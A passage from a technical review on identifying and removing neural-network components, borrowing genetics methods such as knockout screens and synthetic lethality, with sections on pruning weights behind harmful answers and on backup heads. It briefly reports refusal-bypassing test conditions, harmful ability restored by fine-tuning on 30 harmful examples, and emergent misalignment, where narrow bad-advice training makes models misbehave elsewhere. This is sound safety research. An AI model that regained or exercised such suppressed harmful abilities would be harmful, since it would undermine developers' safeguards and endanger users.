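| Components | Attention heads | Attention heads and MLP blocks |
| Number removed from Llama-3.2-3B | 5 of 672 | Roughly a tenth of 700 |
| How they chose them | Accuracy lost when random groups were off | Gradient estimates that recurred in at least half of the examples |
| Components that serve many tasks | Removed from the list | Kept |
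| Test of specificity | Does the same knockout harm general tests? | Do other tasks' circuits harm this task as much? |

MLP blocks probably account for much of the difference. They make up 4% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B but as much as 41% of a circuit, and Bair and colleagues never removed one. They also excluded the heads with the broadest effects. A circuit is bound to include those heads because it is supposed to contain everything important to a task.

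## Sorting components into shared, specific and dispensable

A finished screen shows how much accuracy the model loses on each task without each component. A sorting rule turns a component's losses into a label. Researchers have tried several rules on networks, and the rules can label the same component differently. Four invented components illustrate these disagreements, with losses in percentage points.

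| Component | Target | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average of tasks 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 38 | 35 | 42 | 30 | 36.25 |
| B | 30 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 12 | 1 | 14 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

A is clearly shared, and B is clearly specific. C matters moderately to the target and slightly more to one other task. D hardly matters to any task, at least when it is the only component removed.

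### Subtracting the damage to other tasks

The simplest rule is the specificity gap. For a target task $t$ and $n$ other tasks, it is

$$\text{Gap}(c) = D_t(c) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s \neq t} D_s(c)$$

The gap is 3.75 for A, 29 for B, 8 for C and 0.5 for D, so ranking the components by gap puts B first. Ranking them by damage to the target alone would put A first, and deleting A would wreck the model.

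It also ranks C second, even though task 2 depends on C more than the target does. Averaging spreads the 14-point loss on task 2 over four tasks, so it adds only 3.5 points to the average. A bigger panel makes this worse. If task 2 were one of 50 other tasks, and removing C hurt the remaining 49 as little as it hurts tasks 1, 3 and 4, C's gap would rise from 8 to about 11.

One remedy is to subtract the largest of the other losses instead of their average. This gives −2 for A, 28 for B, −2 for C and 0 for D, so only B stands out. But the largest of many noisy losses is partly due to noise, so a researcher should retest the task with that loss on new questions before rejecting a component because of it.

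Components A and D both have small gaps, so neither version distinguishes them very well, but their average losses are far apart, at 36.25 and 0.5. A researcher therefore has to look at both the average loss and the gap for each component, just as a geneticist looks at both a gene's average effect and how much that effect varies.

### Dividing instead of subtracting

Some methods divide the target's loss by the average loss on other tasks. The ratios are 1.1 for A, 30 for B, 3 for C and 2 for D. B still comes first, but D now ranks above A and close to C. If each task has 100 questions, one point is a single answer. If the model without D had got one more answer right on task 2, D's ratio would have been 4, higher than C's. One more right answer on each of tasks 2 and 4 would have made it infinite.

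Adding a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the denominator reduces the problem. With $\varepsilon$ set to one point, the ratios become 1.07, 15, 2.4 and 0.67, and D drops to last place. The constant has to be about as large as the noise, because a much smaller one prevents division by zero but still lets tiny effects produce large ratios.

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, used a ratio to remove programming ability from several language models, a method they call selective pruning. They scored each neuron $n$ by its importance on a "forget" data set (computer code) and on a "retain" data set (general text):

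$$\text{Score}(n) = \frac{I(D_{\text{forget}}, n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}}, n) + \varepsilon}, \qquad I(D, n) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} |z_n(d)|$$

Here $z_n(d)$ is the neuron's activation on input $d$. Most neurons stay near zero on most text, so a neuron that is often far from zero on code probably carries information about code. The score requires no knockouts, so scoring every neuron takes little compute. But like a count of how often a router picks an expert, it measures how active a component is rather than how much the network depends on it.

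Pochinkov and Schoots deleted the top-scoring 2% of neurons in the MLP blocks, recalculated the scores and repeated the process, because a network can shift a task to other parts after losing some. Deleting neurons in stages worked slightly better than deleting them all at once. In OPT-6.7B, the accuracy of next-token predictions on code had fallen by about 35% when accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%, and by 80% when accuracy on general text had fallen by about 20%. The method separated Python from other programming languages less well than it separated code from general text, as expected if closely related abilities share more neurons.

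In OPT-1.3B, the largest difference between the loss on code and the loss on general text was 60 points for MLP neurons and 28 for attention neurons. In Pythia-1.4B, it was about 46 for both. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that the models differ because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network at each step. OPT was trained with dropout and Pythia was not, but the two families differ in other ways too.

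A related method works on single weights and shrinks them instead of deleting them. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, measure importance by Fisher information, the average squared slope of the model's log-probability with respect to a weight $\theta_i$:

$$F_i(D) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \ln p}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

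A weight has high Fisher information on a data set if slightly changing it alters the model's predictions there a great deal. The method selects a weight if its importance on the forget set is more than $\alpha$ times its importance on the whole training set. It then multiplies that weight by

$$\beta = \min\left(\frac{\lambda\, F_i(D_{\text{all}})}{F_i(D_{\text{forget}})},\; 1\right)$$

where $\lambda$ controls how gentle the reduction is. Suppose the losses of the four components stood in for Fisher information, with tasks 1–4 as the training set, $\alpha = 2.5$ and $\lambda = 1$. The method would leave A and D alone, shrink B to a thirtieth of its size and shrink C to a third. Deleting everything above the threshold would treat C exactly like B, which is why Foster and colleagues chose a graded reduction.

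Dampening was tested on image classifiers. Pochinkov and Schoots later compared it with selective pruning on a classifier that recognises 100 kinds of object. Both methods reduced accuracy on rockets from 93.9% to zero. Accuracy on the other classes fell from 89.8% to 88.9% with dampening and to 89.4% with selective pruning. Separating one kind of picture from the rest is probably easier than separating, for example, hazardous biology from ordinary biology.

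### Subtracting one ranked list from another

A third approach ranks the components twice, once by importance to the target and once by importance to everything worth keeping. It removes the components near the top of the first list, except those that are also near the top of the second:

$$S(p, q) = \text{top}_q(\text{target}) \setminus \text{top}_p(\text{preservation})$$

In the example, the components rank A, B, C, D for the target and A, C, B, D by average loss on the other tasks. Taking the top three for the target and protecting the top one for the other tasks leaves B and C for removal. Protecting the top two leaves only B. D is never removed because it ranks last for the target, so this rule avoids the main weakness of ratios. But ranks don't reflect the size of the effects. C would still rank second for the other tasks if its average loss were 1.1 points instead of 4.

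The leading test of this rule on language models is *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, in which Orgad and colleagues (April 2026) tried to remove the ability to give harmful answers. They scored each weight $w$ on a harmful request and response $x$ by

$$I(w, x) = w \cdot \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial w}$$

where $L$ is the loss, which is high when the model finds the response improbable. Setting $w$ to zero changes the loss by roughly $-I$. A negative score therefore identifies a weight that makes the harmful response more likely, and only weights with negative scores were candidates for deletion. The preservation data consisted of 412 ordinary instructions with answers. For these, the team ignored the sign of the score, because a weight that strongly affects ordinary answers in either direction may be worth keeping.

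The input format affected which weights scored highly. Scoring worked much better on plain text than on text with the usual markers for the user's and the model's turns. Orgad and colleagues suspect that the markers raise the scores of weights that process the format.

After choosing $p$ and $q$ on separate validation data, the team set about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights to zero, or about 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. They then gave the models new harmful requests under several conditions meant to bypass refusals. An automatic grader scored each answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (specific, usable help).

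In the hardest of the main conditions, pruning lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 0.13 and 0.46, so the Llama model and the larger Qwen model kept a good deal of the ability. In nine of 12 further comparisons, the score fell by more than three quarters. General performance held up fairly well, although instruction following declined the most. The Llama model's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68% to 64%.

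Two controls support the claim that the choice of weights mattered. Deleting random weights of similar size from the same parts of the model changed neither harmfulness nor general performance. Deleting the weights that ranked just below the chosen ones reduced harmfulness less, and in the Llama model it damaged instruction following more.

General benchmarks missed some damage to behaviour close to the target. The Llama model refused 2% of a set of harmless questions about personal finance before pruning and 70% afterwards. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of them but often apologised first. Models learn to refuse some requests for financial advice, so this subject may share weights with the behaviour the team was trying to remove.

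The deleted weights contributed to several kinds of harmful content. When Orgad and colleagues chose weights using only examples of one kind, such as malware, deleting them also made the model produce less hate speech and other harmful content. This helps reduce harmful answers in general, but a developer who wanted to remove a single hazardous subject would need a different set of weights.

How well the weights separate also depends on training. The team compared successive versions of OLMo-3-7B, with refusals disabled and a loss of up to 10 points on trivia allowed. Pruning reduced harmfulness by 38.5% in the version trained to follow instructions by imitating examples, and by 94.1% in the next version, which was also trained to prefer some answers over others. Safety training may therefore have concentrated the ability in fewer weights, but confirming this would require a controlled training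 experiment.

The same rule worked on a second problem, emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad advice in one narrow area makes it misbehave in others. Orgad and colleagues found weights linked to bad advice on medicine, extreme sports or finance and deleted them from the model before that training. The pruned models still learned the narrow bad advice but misbehaved less elsewhere. Deleting the weights for harmful answers had a much smaller and less consistent effect, so the two problems seem to depend on mostly different weights.

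### Where the separation failed

Orgad and colleagues used 1,000 trivia questions to represent factual knowledge, and it did not separate from the ability to give harmful answers in any of the three models. This matters for anyone who wants to remove dangerous facts, because those facts may resemble trivia more than they resemble a willingness to help with harmful requests. But "all trivia" is a very broad target, and a narrow set of facts might separate better.

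Pruning did not separate the ability to recognise harmful requests from other abilities in the Llama model either. As pruning increased, the model's accuracy at recognising harm, its accuracy on trivia and the coherence of its answers collapsed together. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, pruning did remove the ability, and the team reports that other abilities stayed largely intact. However, the pruned model answered "no" to almost every request, harmful or not, and its average on a set of reasoning tests fell from 66% to 51%. At least one of those tests asks yes-or-no questions, so the deleted weights may help the model say "yes" to any question, much as some attention heads help it pick a lettered option on any subject.

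Even when two sets of weights barely overlap, deleting one can change the ability linked to the other, which limits what comparing the sets can show. The team found separate sets for producing harmful answers, refusing, explaining why a request is harmful and recognising harm. Any two of these sets shared less than 3.3% of their combined weights. But in the Qwen model, deleting the weights for explaining harm raised the harmfulness of its answers from 0.17 to 0.51 in one condition. In the Llama model, the same deletion made answers on harmful topics incoherent but hardly affected answers to trivia questions.

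Two methods of finding the weights behind refusal in the Llama model selected almost entirely different weights, but deleting either set affected behaviour similarly. Two sets of weights can therefore belong to the same mechanism even if they barely overlap, so a small overlap between two lists is weak evidence that two capabilities are separate. Showing that they are separate requires deleting the weights and testing both capabilities.

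The removal was partly reversible. Training the pruned models on 30 harmful examples restored much of their ability to give harmful answers, although these answers were often less useful than those of unpruned models given the same training. The pruned models could also still explain why a request was harmful. Both results suggest that pruning disrupted the production of harmful answers but left much of the underlying knowledge in place.

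### Loss curvature as a measure of how widely a network uses a weight

All the rules so far require examples of the target capability. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find narrowly used parts of a network without such examples. Training leaves a network near a point where small changes to its weights no longer reduce the loss. Moving the weights a small distance $\delta$ from there in some direction raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\delta^2$, where $\kappa$ is the curvature in that direction. The network is therefore more sensitive to changes in directions of high curvature.

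Averaged over many texts, curvature is higher in the directions that serve widely used functions than in those that serve single memories. For a single memorised text, the curvature is very high in some directions, because slightly changing the right weights makes the model forget the text, but these directions differ from text to text. A direction with a curvature of 100 for one text in a thousand and 0 for the rest has an average of 0.1, while a direction with a curvature of 2 for every text has an average of 2.

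Computing the full curvature of a large model is impractical, so Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC. For a weight matrix $W$ with inputs $a$ and loss gradients $g$ at its outputs, it is

$$F_W \approx G \otimes A, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top], \quad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$$

Each eigenvector $u_i$ of $G$, paired with an eigenvector $v_j$ of $A$, defines one direction in the weight matrix. Its curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues, $\lambda_i\mu_j$. The method keeps the directions with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share $\rho$ of the total, and deletes the rest:

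$$W' = \sum_{(i,j) \in S} \left(u_i^\top W v_j\right) u_i v_j^\top$$

where $S$ is the set of pairs it keeps. The unit here is a pattern spread across many weights, so the method can delete a direction without setting any individual weight to zero.

The four components don't give curvature directly, but their average loss over ordinary text can serve as a proxy. Suppose the target makes up 1% of that text and the four other tasks make up the rest equally. The averages are then 36.3 for A, 1.3 for B, 4.1 for C and 0.5 for D. Keeping 60% of their total protects only A. Keeping 90% protects A and C, and removes B and D. This method finds B without using any information about the target, but it would also remove any component that serves some other rare ability.

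Merullo and colleagues applied the method to three layers of MLP weights in OLMo-2 7B, keeping 60% of the curvature. They measured how much of its original performance the model retained on different kinds of task.

| Kind of task | Performance retained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
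| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The curvature method cut exact recitation of famous historical quotations from 99.9% to 16.1%, although it had not used them as examples. A competing method, trained to remove other memorised passages, left recitation at 60%. Perplexity on general text rose from 19.0 to 22.8 with the curvature method and to 23.6 with the competing one. The curvature method still used some labelled data, because the team used memorised passages to choose which layers to edit.

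The damage to mathematics was quite specific. On one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. This is consistent with the knockout studies in which arithmetic depended on a few heads, or on components that other tasks hardly needed. Merullo and colleagues can't say whether the model memorised arithmetic facts or calculates them with precise machinery that few other tasks use, because low average curvature shows only that a direction is narrowly used.

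Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. Accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78% of its original value, while accuracy at naming countries' largest cities changed little. Hazardous facts about obscure pathogens may likewise lie in low-curvature directions, but deleting all of those directions would also remove arithmetic and many harmless facts. If the hazardous facts do lie there, a developer could use curvature to narrow the search and then use target data to choose among those directions, though this combination is only a proposal.

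### Using the genetic rules on the same components

The rules for sorting genes work differently because they first decide whether each cell line needs a gene and only then compare the lines. To use the Bayes factor in the same way, a researcher would need reference components to show what losses look like when a task does and does not need a component. Suppose needed components cause an average loss of 25 points with a standard deviation of 12, while unneeded ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 3. If both distributions are normal, a loss of $d$ points scores

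$$\log_2 \text{BF}(d) = \log_2 \frac{\mathcal{N}(d;\, 25,\, 12)}{\mathcal{N}(d;\, 0,\, 3)}$$

A loss of 1 point scores −4.8, a loss of 6 scores −0.9, a loss of 12 scores 8.7, and a loss of 14 scores 13.1. Applying the cutoff of 6 from the CRISPR screens to these scores gives each component a list of the tasks that depend on it.

| Component | Tasks that need it | Loss on its least affected task | Label |
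|---|---|---|---|
| A | All five | 30 | Shared |
| B | Target only | 0 | Specific |
| C | Target and task 2 | 0 | Neither shared nor specific |
| D | None | 0 | Dispensable, or backed up |

Counting tasks shows that C also contributes to task 2, which was hidden in the average. If task 2 is among the capabilities to keep, the developer can leave C alone or look for smaller parts inside it that serve only the target. No rule can classify D, because every rule starts from single knockouts, which give the same result whether a component does nothing or has a backup.

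A component would count as shared if removing it impaired more than a cutoff number of tasks. The Adaptive Daisy Model sets that cutoff from the data, but it needs far more than four components and five tasks, and the tasks must be grouped sensibly. If ten of 20 tasks are mathematics tests, removing a mathematics head could impair half the tasks and make the head look shared. A researcher could avoid this by grouping tasks by ability, just as the two-step version of the model groups cell lines by tissue.

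The percentile rule for genes uses a component's rank in the tasks that depend on it least. With only five tasks, this is roughly its rank in the least affected task. A ranks first in every task, so the rule labels it shared. The rule does not separate B, C and D, because it only identifies shared components.

Li and Subramani used something close to a threshold across tasks to find the 17 components that all six circuits share in Llama-3.2-3B. They chose by hand how often a component had to recur across a task's examples, and this choice strongly affected the result. With one attribution method, components that recurred in at least 85% of examples made up an average of 61% of each example's circuit, while those that recurred in every example made up only 39%. Li and Subramani also picked the components by gradient estimates, whereas the genetic rules start from measured damage.

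The proposal to score components by the Bayes factor or the percentile rule rests on an analogy with genetics. Vinceti and colleagues suggest a further step, using the core genes from many screens as the reference set for classifying genes in a single new screen. Similarly, the shared components from one large screen of a base model could calibrate smaller screens of its fine-tuned versions.

### The transistors that only one game needed

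The main objection to all these rules is that a component can be necessary for only one of the tested tasks without being specialised for it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, demonstrated this on a simulated chip from an early Atari games console. Engineers know exactly how the chip works, so the results could be compared with the right answer. Jonas and Kording disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and tested whether the chip could still start each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

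Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, and removing any one of another 1,565 made no difference. Removing any one of the remaining 385 affected one or two games. When only one game stopped, the transistor was part of a simple circuit, such as one that adds two numbers, which that game happened to need at startup and the other two did not. A knockout screen would label such transistors specific, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading" and doubt that it would generalise to other games.

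A larger panel would correct many of these labels. Testing more games would probably reveal others that depend on the same circuit, just as including task 2 shows that C is used for that task as well as the target. Without task 2, C would have a gap of 11.3 and look specific to the target.

The number of tasks needed depends on how rare the component's other uses are. If a fraction $f$ of all possible tasks need a component, a random panel of $n$ tasks includes none of them with probability $(1-f)^n$. For a component that 5% of tasks need, this probability is 81% with four tasks and 8% with 50. If only 1% of tasks need it, the probability is still 61% with 50 tasks, and reducing it to 5% takes about 300. Researchers choose the tasks in real panels, so they can do better than random sampling by including those most closely related to the target.

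Even a very large panel of tasks shows only which tasks need a component, not what the component does. Each game uses many of the chip's operations, so adding more games does not isolate any one of them. Jonas and Kording suggest that making the chip repeat a single mathematical operation would have produced more meaningful results. For a language model, plain sums would work better than word problems, which also require reading and planning.

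A developer who only wants to remove a capability can accept some ignorance of what a component computes, because deleting the component is safe if nothing worth keeping needs it. That ignorance is a more serious problem if the developer also claims that the capability is gone. Disabling a transistor can stop Donkey Kong from starting, but the game's program remains intact in the cartridge and will run again on any working chip.

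## Components that back each other up, and the double knockouts that reveal them

Single knockouts cannot distinguish a useless component from one that has a backup. The difference matters because deleting a component that has a backup leaves the capability in place. Geneticists have the same problem and solve it by knocking out two genes at once.

### Synthetic lethality

Two genes are synthetic lethal if a cell can survive losing either one but dies, or grows far worse, after losing both. Doctors already use this effect to treat cancer. Some breast, ovarian and prostate tumours lack a working BRCA1 or BRCA2 gene, which cells use to repair DNA. Drugs that block PARP1, another DNA repair protein, kill these tumour cells but do much less harm to healthy cells, whose BRCA genes still work. *Benchmarking genetic interaction scoring methods for identifying synthetic lethality* (Ajmal, Nandi and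 colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first approved therapy based on synthetic lethality.

To recognise such a pair, geneticists need to know how badly cells would grow if the two losses had nothing to do with each other. Let $W$ be the number of cells with a knockout at the end of an experiment, divided by the number there would be if the knockout were harmless. Independent losses should multiply, so the interaction score is

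$$\varepsilon = W_{ab} - W_a W_b$$

Suppose losing gene $a$ leaves 90% of the expected cells and losing gene $b$ leaves 80%. Losing both should leave 72%. If only 10% remain, the score is −0.62. A score near zero means the genes do not interact, and a positive score means the cells grow better than expected.

Pooled screens report log fold changes, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

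$$\text{dLFC} = \text{LFC}_{ab} - (\text{LFC}_a + \text{LFC}_b)$$

In the same example, the single knockouts have log fold changes of −0.15 and −0.32, so the expected value for the pair is −0.47. The observed value is −3.32, which gives a difference of −2.85.

Adding the effects of single knockouts seems to predict the combined effect of independent losses well. Esmaeili Anvar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient gene knockout and genetic interaction screening*, built strings of seven guides. Each guide targeted either an essential or a nonessential gene, and the team screened all 128 combinations. The sum of the single effects explained 78–91% of the variation among strings with two essential genes. Growth stopped getting worse once a string targeted four or five essential genes, presumably because it was already near its minimum.

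### Genes that single knockouts miss

*Multiplex enCas12a screens detect functional buffering among paralogs* (Dede, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2020) examined 7,282 genes that are active at a steady level in nearly all cancer cell lines. Of these, 3,032 (42%) were not essential in any of 684 single-knockout screens, even though genes that are so consistently active probably have a function.

Some of these genes have paralogs, which are genes that descend from the same ancestor through duplication and often still do similar work. Dede and colleagues found paralogs whose protein sequences match by at least 35% for 27.9% of the never-essential genes and 11.6% of the commonly essential ones. Backups of this kind can therefore explain only part of the 42%.

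The team then tested 405 pairs of genes, nearly all of them paralogs, in a lung, a colorectal and an ovarian cancer line. They used Cas12a, a relative of Cas9 that can use two guides from one molecule, and targeted each pair with 18 guide combinations. To measure each gene alone, they combined its guides with guides against nonessential genes, so those cells also received two cuts. They counted a pair as synthetic lethal if its dLFC was more than three standard deviations below the mean for all pairs, with both figures calculated without the most extreme 5% of pairs.

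Twenty-four pairs met this threshold in at least one cell line, 19 in at least two and 14 in all three. One such pair is CNOT7 and CNOT8, which make interchangeable parts of the same protein complex. Even among pairs chosen as likely backups, 94% did not meet it.

A screen can miss two genes that back each other up. Dede and colleagues tested four gene pairs from a complex called SWI/SNF, including two that are well known to be synthetic lethal in other cells. None of the four showed an effect, most likely because the three cell lines did not need the complex at all. Likewise, if two attention heads back each other up in arithmetic, removing both will seem harmless unless the tests include arithmetic.

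### Why lists of interacting pairs disagree

Testing more cell lines reveals more variation in which gene pairs are synthetic lethal. Harle, Offord and colleagues (2025), in *A compendium of synthetic lethal gene pairs*, tested 472 pairs in 27 melanoma, lung and pancreatic cancer lines and found 117 that were synthetic lethal in at least one. No pair was synthetic lethal in all 27 lines, though four were in 25. More than half of the 117 were synthetic lethal in only one to five lines, and cancer type did not explain which lines.

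Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Ajmal and colleagues applied five scoring methods to five sets of double-knockout screens and found that none was best on all of them. They recommend Gemini-Sensitive as a first choice because it did well on most sets and comes with usable software. On one measure, the best method for a data set was often the one developed by the team that produced the data.

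In *Z-scores outperform similar methods for analyzing CRISPR paralog synthetic lethality screens*, Chou, Esmaeili Anvar and colleagues (2025) prefer to scale dLFC by its spread, much as Dede and colleagues did. The two comparisons used different standards. Chou and colleagues looked for the method whose hits agreed best across cell lines, which penalises pairs that matter only in some cells. Ajmal and colleagues used lists of pairs inferred from single-knockout screens of cells that had already lost, or hardly used, one of the two genes. Nobody has a definitive list of true pairs. Chou and colleagues think it reasonable to expect an overlap of about 50% between good screens.

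Yeast geneticists have tested far more than hand-picked pairs of genes, most notably for the large interaction map that Costanzo and colleagues published in 2016. In *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system*, Towlson and Barabási (2019) summarise the yeast research as showing that most interacting pairs involve genes that already affect growth by themselves, and that interactions among three genes tend to be weaker than those between two. A search limited to components that look dispensable would therefore find pure backups but might miss many other interactions.

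### Backup heads and self-repair

The best-known backups in a language model are attention heads in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence that introduces Mary and John and stops after "John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and raise its score. *Interpretability in the Wild* found that when these heads are removed, other heads do the same job.

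In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the loss these backups make up for. They used the margin, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Logits are the raw scores that the model converts to probabilities. Knocking out all three name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Knocking out the name movers and the backups at once did 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate knockouts added together.

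Researchers soon found similar effects elsewhere. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described whole layers compensating for one another in a model called Chinchilla 7B and named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda studied the effect more systematically under the name self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) gives their measure:

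$$\Delta\text{logit} \approx -DE_{\text{head}} + \text{self-repair}$$

Here $DE_{\text{head}}$ is what the head contributes directly to the margin. If a head contributes 1.0 and the margin falls by only 0.6 without it, self-repair is 0.4.

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* also reports that fine-tuning on the name task increased self-repair for one name mover. The paper suggests that training with dropout may encourage backups, but dropout cannot be necessary, because the Pythia models were trained without it and also show self-repair. The effect of fine-tuning matters more here, because a list of backups made for a base model may be incomplete for a fine-tuned version.

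### Backups, suppressors and normalisation

Normalisation can offset a knockout without any component changing its output, so an offset doesn't always mean there is a backup. Removing a head often shortens the residual vector, and the model then rescales the vector to its usual length. If the length falls from 10 to 9, rescaling enlarges everything that remains by about 11%.

Weaker suppression can also offset a loss. Some heads lower the score of whatever name the model is about to predict. When the name movers are removed, these heads have less to suppress, so they lower the right answer's score by less.

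Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated these effects with an exact sum:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$D$ is the direct contribution lost with the disabled heads, and $H$ is the fall in the margin. $R$ is the relief from suppression, $B$ is the net extra contribution of all other heads and MLP blocks, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. When the ten strongest name-retrieving heads in GPT-2 XL were knocked out, the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. Other components supplied 0.51 and relief from suppression supplied 0.32, leaving about 0.14 for normalisation.

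Gong and colleagues tested the effect of normalisation directly by repeating the knockouts with every rescaling factor fixed at its value in the intact model. The known backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance, while the average growth among other heads fell below zero, which made the real backups easier to find.

A more basic dispute concerns whether backups lie dormant until they are needed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they don't. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect. Instead of only deleting this signal, the team turned it down gradually and then reversed it. A dormant backup should do nothing until the signal falls below some level and then switch on. What they saw were nearly straight lines:

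$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

$E_r$ is component $r$'s contribution to the verdict, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the main signal, which is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the signal is gone. A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that $r$ counteracts the main signal. Of 81 components tested, 68 had a reliable slope, 52 of them negative. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the method could reach in the name circuit followed the same law, all with negative slopes.

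On this account, a knockout relieves an opposition that is always present, rather than activating a dormant component. The evidence for a linear response is good within the normal range of the signal, but it comes mainly from a single task with a one-word answer. When removing a capability, what the compensation does matters more than where it comes from. The joint knockouts by Gong and colleagues show that GPT-2's backup heads do support the right name once the name movers are gone.

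### Less repair in larger models, spread over more heads

Gupta and colleagues also compared six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. From each model, they cut enough heads to remove 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The smallest model restored about 0.55 logits, which left its margin slightly higher than before the removal, while the largest restored only about 0.12.

The larger model had less suppression to release, about 0.2 logits compared with 1.1 in the smallest. The net response of its other heads was also smaller, although some of them still helped. In a related test on the 12-billion-parameter model, the knockout lowered the margin by 0.58 on its own and by 0.88 when the team also prevented selected backup heads from responding.

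A single knockout may therefore be less misleading in a large model, but backups may also be harder to find there. One head accounted for 90% of the helpful response in the 1-billion-parameter model, while it took 34 heads to account for the same share in the 12-billion-parameter model. If dozens of heads each take over a little, no pair will show a large interaction, and a researcher would have to knock out whole groups to find the backup. The result comes from one simple task and much smaller models, so it is weak evidence of how backups work for hazardous knowledge in today's best models.

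### An interaction score for components

For two components $A$ and $B$, the network version of the score is

$$I = \Delta_{AB} - (\Delta_A + \Delta_B)$$

where each $\Delta$ is the damage from a knockout. If losing $A$ costs 2 points of accuracy, losing $B$ costs 3 and losing both costs 45, the interaction is 40 points. The sign is the reverse of the genetic score because $\Delta$ measures damage, whereas $W$ measures growth.

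A negative interaction often means that two components work in sequence. If one head finds a number and another passes it on, removing either or both may lower performance by the same 40 points, so the interaction is −40. Researchers use the word "redundancy" for both positive and negative interactions. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, in a forum post on measuring interactions, use it for parts that can replace each other, which gives a positive score. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, uses it for parts whose joint effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects, which gives a negative score.

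That study also shows why the interaction should be left as a difference rather than divided by the expected effect. The largest ratio it reports, 0.68, came from an interaction of only 0.12 and an expected effect of 0.18, while the clearest interaction, −1.81, had a ratio of only −0.24.

Even a large positive interaction does not prove that $B$ is a backup. Suppose $A$ contributes 1.0 logit to the right answer and the rest of the network makes up 0.4 of that when $A$ is removed. The table compares a backup that starts raising the right answer's logit with a suppressor that stops lowering it.

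| | $B$ is a backup | $B$ is a suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of $B$ in the intact model | 0 | −0.4 |
| Contribution of $B$ without $A$ | 0.4 | 0 |
| Damage from removing $A$ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Damage from removing $B$ | 0 | −0.4 |
| Damage from removing both | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Interaction | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Extra damage from removing $B$ after $A$ | 0.4 | 0 |

The interaction is the same in both cases, but deleting the suppressor along with $A$ has no more effect than deleting $A$ alone. A developer therefore needs both the interaction and the figure in the last row, $\Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A$.

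### How the scale changes the answer

Whether two components interact can depend on how a researcher measures the damage. Suppose the right answer to a two-option question leads by 5 logits. $A$ and $B$ each contribute 3, and the rest of the network contributes −1. Neither component's contribution changes when the other is removed.

| Measure | Intact | Without $A$ | Without $B$ | Without both | Interaction |
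|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 5 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Loss | 0.007 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.313 | 1.07 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

The two components don't interact at all when the effect is measured by the margin, but they are a perfect case of synthetic lethality when it is measured by accuracy. Both results are correct. The margin shows that neither component takes over from the other, yet the model keeps answering correctly until both are gone. A developer planning a removal needs to know the accuracy result.

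Floors can even reverse the sign. Take a test with four options, where guessing scores 25%. The intact model scores 85%, it scores 45% without either component, and it scores 25% without both. The separate losses add up to 80 points, but the model has only 60 points to lose, so the interaction is −20. The genetic approach would instead use the share of above-chance accuracy that survives:

$$w = \frac{\text{Acc} - \text{chance}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{intact}} - \text{chance}}$$

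Each single knockout leaves a third of the model's above-chance accuracy, so the double knockout should leave a ninth. It leaves none, which gives $\varepsilon = -0.11$ and makes the double knockout look slightly more damaging than expected. Neither figure is reliable, because once a model is guessing, further damage cannot show up in its accuracy. Loss is more informative because it can keep rising after accuracy has reached chance.

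Floor effects are less of a problem when each component in a pair has little effect alone. Gemini-Sensitive discards gene pairs in which losing one gene alone is already very harmful. Ajmal and colleagues found that this filter modestly improved its results on most data sets.

### Half a million pairs

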